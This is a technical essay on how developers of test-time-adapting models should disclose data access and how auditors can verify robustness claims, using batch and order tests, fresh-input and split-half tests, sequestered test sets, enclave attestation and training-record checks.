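A robustness claim for a system that adapts during the test should give the batch size, the order of the inputs, the number of passes, and whether the system gave each answer before or after seeing later inputs. Otherwise, an operator may expect the score from shuffled batches of 200 to hold for a folder of pictures sorted by type, where the same method could collapse.

Many benchmark tests reset the network to a fresh copy for each type of corruption, so the method benefits from information about when one shift ends and another begins. An operator whose cameras encounter fog one day and glare the next may not have this information, so the developer should explain what triggered each reset.

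The statement must also give the frozen model's error on the same inputs. Without it, a reader may credit the adaptation with accuracy that the original model already had. A comparison on source data is useful too, because adaptation can make a model worse at its original task. Rusak and colleagues adapted a network to ImageNet-C and then tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using normalisation statistics suited to those photographs. Its accuracy was 74.2% before adaptation. After adaptation to the most severe corruptions, it averaged 69.8% with robust pseudo-labels and 68.0% with entropy minimisation. Adapting to the mildest corruptions caused no loss.

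Finally, the developer should describe the conditions under which the score holds, such as the cameras, the approximate mix of inputs, and whether the system continues to update. Buyers tend to read a score without conditions as a general property of the product. Making the conditions measurable helps an operator notice when they no longer apply.

### A vague claim and a full one

In the running example, a developer might advertise:

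> Our classifier is robust to night-time photography, with an error of only 12% on customer data.

A developer at any of the four access levels could have written this. Here is a full version for a developer at level 2, with invented details:

> On 1,000 photographs that this customer's 12 cameras took from 16 to 22 March 2026, the adapted classifier had an error of 12% (95% interval: 10% to 14%), compared with 17% for the original. Adaptation lowered the error from 20% to 13% on the 800 night-time photographs, but raised it from 5% to 8% on the 200 daytime photographs and from 8% to 9% on 10,000 held-out source photographs. The developer used access level 2 and adapted the classifier to 2,000 unlabelled photographs that the same cameras took from 1 to 14 March, none of which is among the scored photographs. The developer recomputed the normalisation statistics, adjusted the scale and shift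 parameters by minimising entropy in one pass, and then froze the classifier. The batches contained 200 photographs in random order. The developer had already chosen all settings on artificially darkened source photographs. An outside firm labelled the scored photographs. The developer saw no target labels, fixed the classifier before seeing any scores, and scored each version once. The network's pretraining images came from the public internet, and the developer does not know whether they included photographs from these cameras. The result applies to the frozen classifier on photographs from these 12 cameras when about 80% are taken at night. The developer has not tested infrared photographs or other customers' cameras.

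The longer version shows that the adapted classifier made 16 mistakes on the daytime photographs, where the original made 10. The advertisement leaves this out. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the result on 10,000 source photographs makes a real loss of accuracy more likely. If the error rates for each type of photograph stayed the same, a customer with more than 70% daytime photographs would get fewer errors with the original classifier.

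### How SERPO separates adaptation from scoring

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, comes close to this standard. It extends test-time reinforcement learning to questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. A majority vote does not work well for such questions because two good answers may use different words and cover different points.

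For each question, a frozen copy of the original model writes a list of criteria for a good answer. Another frozen copy estimates how likely each sampled answer is to meet each criterion, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring answers. The method revises the criteria as the answers improve and drops those that repeatedly fail to separate better answers from worse ones.

Wang and colleagues set out in advance what the method could use during adaptation:

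| Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|
| The unlabelled test questions | Reference answers and the benchmark's official criteria |
| The model's own sampled answers | Feedback from people or from the final grader |
| Criteria and statistics derived from these | Scores from external reward models |
| Frozen copies of the original model | Extra documents and newly generated tasks |

The adapted model also receives two separate scores. The first is for new answers to the adaptation questions, marked by a grader that the method had no access to, and is a level 3 result. The second is for answers to questions from other benchmarks, with no further updates to the model.

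Qwen3-4B improved from 32.3 to 49.8 on the 500 questions it had adapted to from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, it improved only from 53.8 to 54.7. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically varied by more than half a point, so the MedQA gain could be noise. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, the score rose from 59.8 to 62.5. A buyer using a frozen copy of this model would probably see a gain of less than 17 points.

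The held-out benchmarks differ from HealthBench in more than their questions, so it is hard to tell from them how much the gain depends on adapting to the test questions. The small gain on MedQA may be due as much to its multiple-choice format as to the lack of adaptation to its questions. The model was adapted to only 500 of HealthBench's questions, so testing it on some of the others would give a clearer answer.

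Wang and colleagues state that scores never affected the rewards, the choice of questions, the stopping time or the choice of checkpoint. Their main results all come from the model after 30 passes. They also report the best checkpoints from a longer run, labelled as such. In that run, they compared SERPO with a method that rewards statements appearing in at least half of the sampled answers. After 60 passes, the other method scored 63.8 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, but its best checkpoint in the second half of the run scored 69.9. For SERPO, the two figures were 75.8 and 75.9. Reporting only the best checkpoints, without disclosing how they were selected, would have raised the other method's score by about six points and left SERPO's almost unchanged.

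Their list of permitted information covers only the adaptation stage. HealthBench was released nearly three months before this version of Qwen3-4B, so the model's earlier training could have included the questions. A complete data-access statement would also include what is known about whether it did.

### Why overlap statistics are not enough

Developers of language models already have a measure of earlier exposure, train-test overlap, which is the extent to which the test data appear in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 models whose developers had published results on public test sets before September 2024. Only nine had enough public information for others to judge the overlap. Four had developers who had released the training data, and the other five had developers who had published their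 method for measuring overlap and their findings. This standard was fairly low, because Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the methods.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 companies assessed adequately disclosed overlap. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the results do not show a fall from nine to zero. But the newer study includes OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which all had a model among the earlier nine. Either the different criteria changed the outcome for these companies, or they disclosed less about their newer models.

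Overlap can greatly change what a score means. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces and claimed there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

However, an overlap statistic compares the test set with the training data, so it would not detect a developer using the test inputs to change the model later. Suppose a company takes a public model with no overlap, applies test-time reinforcement learning to the benchmark's questions, and publishes the improved score. It could truthfully cite the original developer's figure of zero overlap without having access to the original training data.

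The statistic also does not detect importance weighting, because the target inputs never become training examples. The same is true if the developer uses those inputs to choose a prompt, a threshold or a checkpoint.

Even when the statistic detects an overlap, it may not show whether the model was trained on the labels. SQuAD is a reading test with questions about passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia was probably trained on those passages, but not necessarily on the questions and their answers. A single percentage would also count very different kinds of match alike. When Zhang and colleagues looked for overlaps between many test sets and The Pile, a public collection of training text, some of the matches were leaked mathematics problems, while others were news quotations or stock phrases such as "If you have any questions, please feel free to give me a call."

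The usual technique for measuring overlap between training and test data searches for identical runs of words or characters, so it misses paraphrases and translations. "Training data" is also ambiguous, because a language model usually goes through several stages of training, each with its own data. An overlap statistic is still worth including in a data-access statement as evidence of earlier exposure to the test data, if the developer explains which stages it covers.

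### What the law requires

Few of these details are legally required. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as certain medical devices and recruitment tools. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties and simplifies the documentation required of smaller companies. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

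The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider must also describe the data and the testing procedures in technical documentation, and the system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of these provisions separately requires the provider to say whether the developer used the test inputs without their labels.

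The 2024 definitions give a partial answer. Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. If a developer used test inputs to adjust a network's scale and shift parameters, those inputs count as training data, labelled or not, and an evaluation on the same inputs is hard to call independent. A developer who only recomputed the normalisation statistics could argue that no learnable parameter had changed. A provider should check these points against the amended text. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes.

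### Guidance and voluntary standards

In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that test data should be independent of training data, with attention to shared patients, sites and equipment. The principle does not mention unlabelled inputs, but a developer who adapts a model to the test inputs makes the two sets dependent.

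In the United States, a manufacturer can also get planned changes to a device authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and their likely effects. For a system that adapts in use, this plan would be a sensible place to specify the batch size, resets and limits on updates.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests for language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The draft is mainly about measuring capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. Following it would not replace a data-access statement.

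NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the test data secret prevents earlier exposure, but a model that updates during the test still learns from the inputs it is scored on. Anyone reporting results from such a test would therefore still need to state whether the model was frozen.

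The most specific advice comes from researchers and has no legal force. Zhang and colleagues want every developer who reports results on a public test set to release the training data or publish overlap statistics. Rusak and colleagues recommend choosing settings on separate types of corruption and comparing new methods with simple, well-tuned baselines. The data-access statement is also only a recommendation, but a buyer can make it binding by putting it in the purchase contract.

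### Objections about cost and confidentiality

Most of these items are already in configuration files and experiment logs, so collecting them should take hours. Running the frozen model on the test inputs takes one extra round of predictions. A labelled held-out set is more expensive, but developers already need labelled target data to measure the error rate.

Overlap statistics take more work, since the developer has to search an enormous collection of text. Someone who built on another company's model may be unable to do this at all, and can reasonably write "unknown". Weak incentives also seem to be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard procedure with shared tools, which interested Writer, Meta and Cohere, among others, but adoption has been limited. The researchers attribute this to a lack of incentives for transparency.

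A developer can describe the target data without disclosing them, even when they are medical images or a customer's private photographs, for which the objection about confidentiality is stronger. For medical images, the statement can give the number of scans, the month and the type of scanner without naming the hospital. A developer who wants to protect a method can describe it generally, for example as "a label-free update to less than 1% of the parameters", and show an auditor the details under a confidentiality agreement.

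Commercial companies can disclose much more than most do. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 out of 100 for transparency, while the average was about 41. Their index covers many subjects besides test data, and even IBM did not adequately disclose overlap, so the score does not prove that every item here is easy to disclose. But it suggests that commercial secrecy alone cannot explain other companies' low scores.

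Some items reveal almost nothing about the data or the method. These include the access level, whether the model was scored on the same inputs it adapted to, whether anyone saw target labels or scores, and the frozen model's error. If a developer refuses to provide them, a buyer can reasonably treat the result as level 4.

A level 3 score can be the most relevant one for a hospital that processes each night's scans together. Developers may also worry that buyers will see level 3 as a kind of cheating, but by describing the batches and resets they can show that the test matched the hospital's routine.

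## How an auditor tests a claim by running the system

An auditor who can run the system can test the data-access statement. Running the system can show whether it adapts during a test, and can give evidence about whether the developer had already adapted it to the inputs used to compute the advertised score. These questions need separate tests, because a model that the developer adapted and then froze will not adapt further when the auditor runs it.

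### Batch, order and reset tests

A frozen model's answer to an input should depend on nothing but that input. The auditor can check this by sending the same inputs under different conditions:

1. Choose a few hundred probe inputs, including some on which the system is unsure. Send each one alone to a freshly loaded copy of the system, and save the class probabilities as well as the answers.
2. Do exactly the same again. Any differences at this stage are noise.
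3. Send each probe in a batch, and then in another batch of the same size with different neighbours.
4. Send a stream of batches that includes the probes, reload the system, and send the same inputs in a new order.
5. Send thousands of inputs from a single class and then, without a reset, send the probes alone again.
6. Reset the system and send the probes alone one last time.

The table shows what to expect from a frozen model and from the two kinds of adaptation described earlier.

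| Comparison | Frozen model | New normalisation statistics for each batch | Parameter updates after each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batch size, different neighbours | Same | Different | Same |
| New order, so that the batches differ | Same | Different | Different |
| Probes alone, before and after the long stream | Same | Same | Different |
| Probes alone, at the start and after the reset | Same | Same | Same |

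Tent adapts in both ways, so its answers would change in the first three comparisons. In the earlier camera example, mixing images from both cameras in one batch was enough to change an image's predicted class.

The long stream contains a single class because shuffled inputs may change the parameters too little to alter any answer. A run of dogs made the earlier classifier call every cat a dog.

A system can adapt and still pass if it resets after every image, as MEMO does, although MEMO's slowness may reveal that it adapts. A system that updates every night will pass a test that lasts an afternoon, so the auditor should test for longer than any plausible interval between updates. The auditor should also ask the operator to turn off any cache, since stored answers to repeated inputs would hide a change in the model.

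### False alarms from rounding and sampling

A frozen language model can fail these tests too, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, on a computer $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains that graphics processors add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using the server, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

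The researchers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so that it always chose the most probable one. They still got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A language model builds on its own earlier words, so a tiny rounding difference at one token can change the rest of the answer. An image classifier makes only one choice per picture, so rounding has far fewer chances to change the result.

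Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a model's output, using a procedure an auditor could copy. They ran each text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The model's choice of next token never changed between the two solo runs. Batching changed 320 of 32,640 choices in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format), 45 in the more precise float16, and none in the 32-bit format. A rate of about 1% per token is enough to affect many long answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated solutions differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs.

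The noise can also disappear at particular text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size tested. With 384 tokens, it slightly changed the scores at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32. An auditor who measures the noise at only one length could find none, and then mistake rounding at another length for adaptation.

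The best way to distinguish rounding effects from batch-normalisation adaptation is to change only the content of the neighbouring texts, keeping the batch size, the text lengths and the probe's position constant. The processor then normally adds the numbers in the same order, so rounding should give the same result, while adaptation would still change the answer. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a subnetwork that is full may not process further tokens. The neighbouring texts can therefore affect an answer without any adaptation.

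The auditor can also ask for software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with such software, but it was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

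If neither option is available, the auditor can check how large a score gap each change had to overcome. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 tests, rounding changed the choice only when the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of about 4% of choices. If an answer changes where the top token was well ahead, rounding at that step is an unlikely explanation.

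Sampling is a separate source of variation. At temperatures above zero, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so the auditor should fix the random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls only this randomness, not the numerical differences. If the service doesn't accept a seed, the auditor can send each probe many times under each condition and compare how often each answer appears. Testing 200 probes separately at a 5% significance level would make about ten appear to change by chance, so a single test over all the probes is better.

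An auditor of a hosted service may not control the batches or the hardware. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a check for this case, which requires a trusted copy of the declared model:

1. Run the trusted copy on the service's own output, with the same random seed.
2. At each token, measure how far the service's choice falls below the copy's preferred choice.
3. Average this over many tokens, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the range found in honest runs on different kinds of hardware.

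Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method could almost perfectly identify a service that had compressed the model's parameters to four bits within 300 tokens. Small deviations were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of processor, because the honest results then varied more. A slight adaptive update could probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

A provider may also replace the model during the audit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud companies can do this without changing the model's name. If the probes don't get their original answers after the reset, either the reset is incomplete or the auditor is now testing a different model.

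### Scoring a fixed model on fresh inputs

To find out whether an advertised score depends on earlier adaptation to the scored inputs, the auditor needs inputs that the developer cannot have used. The developer first commits to one version of the model by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the string, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same string. The hash should cover the normalisation statistics, prompt, thresholds and code as well as the parameters.

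The auditor then collects new inputs from the target, has them labelled, checks the hash of the files and runs them. The auditor runs the files personally because a hash doesn't show what is running on the developer's server. The new inputs did not exist when the developer froze the model, so the result is a fair score for a frozen copy, whatever the developer did earlier. If it matches the advertised score, a buyer of a frozen copy has little reason to worry about earlier adaptation. A lower score has at least two possible explanations.

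### When the fresh inputs are harder

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a large fresh-input test. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new pictures from the same website, Flickr, and followed the original selection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

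They divide such a change into three parts. If $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its long-run error rates on the distributions behind them, then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first part is the advantage from tuning on the old test set, the second is the difference between the two kinds of data, and the third is chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. A single model's scores cannot separate the other two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had produced false progress, the newest models should have lost the most.

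They concluded that the new pictures were probably harder. For each picture, they had asked at least ten paid annotators whether it showed the named object. They then chose one set of new pictures with about the same approval rates as the old ones, and another with the highest approval rates. The labels were correct in both sets, but average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original score on the first and 2.1 points above it on the second.

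*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that matching the approval rates had made the new test harder, because ten annotators give only a rough estimate of a picture's true approval rate. Suppose that 60% of all annotators would approve each of 80% of the candidate pictures, and 90% would approve each of the rest. Among the candidates that nine out of ten annotators approved, about 29% would then have a true rate of only 60%. Old pictures with the same result are less likely to have such a low true rate, because the original selection had already removed most of the doubtful pictures.

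Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new annotators per picture. The average approval rate was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction also weakened the argument against overfitting, because an extra point on the old test now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. The unexplained drop could come from other differences in the data or from tuning on the old test.

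An auditor who sees only that a system's accuracy drops on fresh inputs might wrongly accuse the developers of training on the test. Comparing the system with a reference model that never had access to the old inputs helps prevent this mistake. Suppose the audited system falls from 84% on the old inputs to 76% on fresh ones, and the reference model falls from 83% to 79%. Harder data probably explain about four of the eight points, and the auditor can ask the developer about the other four.

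The reference model should be about as accurate as the audited system, because less accurate models can lose more accuracy on new data. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, while one that started at 93.0% lost 8.1. They found no sign that tuning caused these drops.

It is better still to avoid the problem by collecting all the inputs at once, splitting them at random and hiding one part from the developer. The two parts then differ only by chance. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but a customer who commissions a system can easily create one. For example, the customer could give the developer 2,000 photographs and withhold 1,000 from the same cameras and weeks.

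### The split-half test

If the developer openly adapts the system to the test inputs, the auditor can measure how much of the gain depends on having seen those particular inputs:

1. Split the test inputs at random into two halves, keeping near-copies, such as photographs from the same minute, in the same half.
2. Start from the version of the model before any adaptation, and score it on both halves.
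3. Adapt it on one half, without labels, and freeze it, including its normalisation statistics.
4. Score the frozen model on both halves.

Suppose the original model scores 70% on each half. After adaptation, it scores 84% on the half it has seen and 80% on the half it hasn't. Ten of the 14 points gained on the half it has seen come from learning what the target is like, so a buyer of the frozen model should expect 80% on new inputs from the same target. The other four come from having seen the scored items. A hospital that adapts the model to each night's scans before reading them may get closer to 84%.

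The four points could also be luck. With 500 inputs in each half, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{500}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}} \approx 0.024,$$

so $z = 0.04/0.024$, or about 1.65 before rounding the standard error. The usual threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is 1.96. A test of this size would detect a true gap of four points only about 38% of the time, so a result below the threshold is no proof that the gap is zero. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each half needs about

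$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.84\times0.16+0.80\times0.20)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}440$$

inputs.

The auditor can get more from the same 1,000 inputs by swapping the halves. A second copy of the original model adapts on the other half, so that every input has one answer from a model that saw it and one from a model that didn't. Inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about the gap. If $b$ inputs are right only when seen and $c$ only when unseen, the test statistic is

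$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The four-point gap means $b-c=40$. If the models disagree on 120 inputs, then $b=80$, $c=40$ and $z$ is about 3.7, which is strong evidence. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, $b$ would be 168, $c$ would be 128 and $z$ would be about 2.3.

Swapping also reduces two sources of error. It no longer matters if one half is easier than the other, because the test compares the two models' answers to the same input. If one adaptation run went better than the other, the better model has an advantage on both the half it has seen and the half it hasn't, and the effects roughly cancel. The formula still treats the inputs as independent, although all the results come from the same two adapted models, so the auditor should repeat the procedure with a few new splits if time allows.

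Each copy adapts to half as many inputs as the developer's system did. With the full set, the distribution gain might be larger and the advantage on seen inputs smaller. The split-half test therefore measures the developer's procedure, not the exact model on sale, so the auditor must still score that model on fresh inputs.

### A split-half check on language models

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a split-half test to check its method, which trains a language model on a benchmark before scoring it on the same benchmark. The first stage applies reinforcement learning to a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format of the task. The second stage applies TTRL, the majority-vote training described earlier, to the benchmark's questions without their answers.

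Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random into 250 training questions and 250 test questions, and ran the check on at least 11 small models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models' scores on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated, and the fitted line lay only slightly below the line of equal scores. They take this as evidence that the gains don't come from overfitting to the questions.

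The small distance between the lines supports that conclusion, but the correlation does not, because it would still be perfect if every model scored four points higher on the questions it had seen. The halves are also so small that, for a model with 70% accuracy, the difference between two random halves has a standard error of up to about four points. If all the models shared one split, as the description suggests, averaging over models would not remove this error. Because there were fewer questions, Wang and Heckel also set the second-stage learning rate to a fifth of the one in their main MATH500 experiments, so the main runs may have overfitted more than the check suggests. Repeating the check with the halves swapped would have given a clearer answer.

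For MATH500, Wang and Heckel took the single labelled example from the benchmark itself, which puts those results at access level 4. The score varied by less than one point across three random choices of example, but having labels at all can matter much more. On MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which the model chooses among four diagnoses, they used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis. Without this first stage of labelled cases, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%, the same as guessing.

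### Should every model adapt before a comparison?

Wang and Heckel developed the method to make comparisons between models fairer. A model that has practised a type of question may outscore an equally capable model that hasn't. Some developers include such practice in training and others don't, so an ordinary test partly measures familiarity. Wang and Heckel follow Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who proposed giving every model the same preparation before the test but used labelled training sets, which many benchmarks lack. The choice of training set can also change a model's score, by over 16 points for one model on MATH500 in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

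The strongest evidence for the method is that different benchmarks agree more closely after adaptation. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but MathQA is multiple-choice. The correlation between their rankings of models rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Before adaptation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. Adaptation removed almost all of this apparent benefit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

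However, most of the scores before adaptation came from other papers, which may exaggerate the change. On MATH500, a Llama base model had a published score of 0.6%, and a version with extra training had 50.0%. After adaptation, Wang and Heckel measured 40.5% and 46.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base model improved, but also because the other model scored lower than its developers had reported.

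It can also make sense to test models without adaptation, because people use most models as they are. Someone who downloads the Llama base model cannot use an ability that further training would bring out. A buyer who relies on a robustness claim expects the model to cope with unfamiliar formats, and adapting it to the test removes that difficulty.

Adaptation also makes results depend on how well each model responds to the training. Wang and Heckel applied the same method to Qwen3 and Gemma models on the clinical benchmark, but used different learning rates for each. They say the method is unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness. In their timing test, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times as long for preparation with labelled data.

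Adapting every model is therefore reasonable for a research group deciding which one to develop further, but a buyer needs the score of the system as it will run. On the clinical benchmark, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% without adaptation and 42.3% with it. A hospital that plans to use the downloaded model unchanged should go by the 21.9%. One willing to train it on local cases, including a few with confirmed diagnoses, might get closer to 42.3%, but that score comes from cases the model had already trained on.

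## How an auditor checks training records and controls access to the data

An auditor who keeps the test inputs secret until the developer has finalized the model doesn't have to find out later whether the developer used them. If the developer already had access to the inputs, the auditor has to rely on training records or on traces the inputs may have left in the model.

### Keeping the test inputs back

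A sequestered test set is one that someone other than the developer holds. In an earlier example, a customer gave the developer 2,000 photographs and withheld 1,000. An auditor could use the withheld photographs as follows:

1. Store the inputs and labels where the developer has no access, and record who collected, labelled and handled them.
2. Obtain the hash of the finished system before releasing anything.
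3. Run the system on the auditor's own computers, from the same starting state each time.
4. Give the developer only the results that both sides agreed on in advance, such as the overall error rate.
5. Log every query, with its date, the system's hash, the inputs sent and the results returned.

The auditor has to limit the results the developer sees, because the developer can work out labels from scores. Suppose the task has yes-or-no answers, and the developer can submit any number of versions and see the exact number of mistakes in each. By changing one answer per version and checking whether the count rises or falls, the developer could learn all 1,000 labels in about 1,000 submissions. Few developers would do this, but choosing the best of 20 versions by their scores uses the same kind of information. The log would then show 20 different hashes, which makes the result level 4.

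If the developer's own server processes the inputs, the developer can copy them, so the auditor should use new inputs to test any later version. Secrecy doesn't stop a system from adapting during the test, so if a system does adapt, its score is still level 3.

### A private test of a private model

An auditor can run the system on their own computers only if the developer hands over the model, which many companies refuse to do. If the developer runs the test instead, the auditor has to hand over the inputs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid both. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which keeps a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. Outsiders can use remote attestation to check which program the enclave runs. A secure chip computes hashes of the program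 and the underlying firmware, and signs them with a key that nobody can extract.

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes the public key with a signed attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the image they expect.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test data and scoring code, so that only this enclave can read them.
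4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in isolation and outputs a single overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test data and the scoring code, and publishes it in a log.

A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log before running it. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. Every user session gets a new enclave with empty memory, so updates from one customer's inputs cannot carry over to another customer's session.

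In the enclave, the prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. However, their prices for 100,000 tokens are \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on ordinary processors without one, and \$0.12 on the graphics processor. By these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, and the factor of 21.7 seems to compare the two options without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five.

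The model also had to be compressed to four bits per parameter to fit in the limited memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a buyer of the uncompressed model could not rely on the attested score.

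Both sides have to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have found attacks on several types of enclave. Repeating the audit on hardware from different vendors would let each reader decide which attestation to trust. But it would also give attackers more targets, and breaking one enclave is enough to leak the model or the test set. If the developer had the inputs before the test, as is possible with a public benchmark, a correctly attested score could still come from a model adapted to them.

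### Replaying parts of a training run

Suppose that a developer claims to have adapted a model only to the customer's 2,000 photographs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose methods for checking this kind of claim, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor combines cheaper checks:

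1. Check the random seed. The developer must calculate it from a hash of the dataset, and the seed then determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. Look for recent memories. A model fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well. The auditor subtracts the loss on an example from the average loss on held-out data, and the difference should usually peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example.
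3. Look for unusually large changes in the parameters between checkpoints.
4. Retrain suspicious segments, and a few random ones, from one checkpoint to the next. Rounding prevents an exact match, so the auditor allows a small difference.

With 1% of the training examples, the first two checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2, a small language model, using a training run divided into 18 segments. The checks detected a transcript that joined two different runs, another with invented checkpoints, and others that listed more data than the model had trained on.

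Undeclared data are harder to find, because an auditor must know what the examples are to test whether the model memorised them. Retraining the segment that contained undeclared data revealed additions as small as 5% of its declared data. But if one of 18 segments contains undeclared data and none looks suspicious, an auditor who retrains two at random has only an 11% chance of including it.

Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment had about 490 million tokens. A developer who secretly trains on the test inputs usually adds far less than that. A test set of 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each would be 0.04% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions.

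The method also excludes reinforcement learning and training on data as they arrive, including test-time reinforcement learning and adaptation to a live stream, because the developer cannot calculate a seed from data that do not exist yet. A developer who collects all 2,000 photographs before adapting the model could still use the method in principle. The auditor would need access to the data, code and parameters, as well as hardware that can reproduce the training closely enough.

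### Signing each update during training

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer produces the evidence while the model trains. A program running alongside the training records every update. Each record contains hashes of the batch of data, a hash of the previous record, short fingerprints, called sketches, of the parameters and the optimiser's internal state before and after the update, and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. The sketches at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next, so the developer cannot insert an unrecorded update between them without causing a mismatch.

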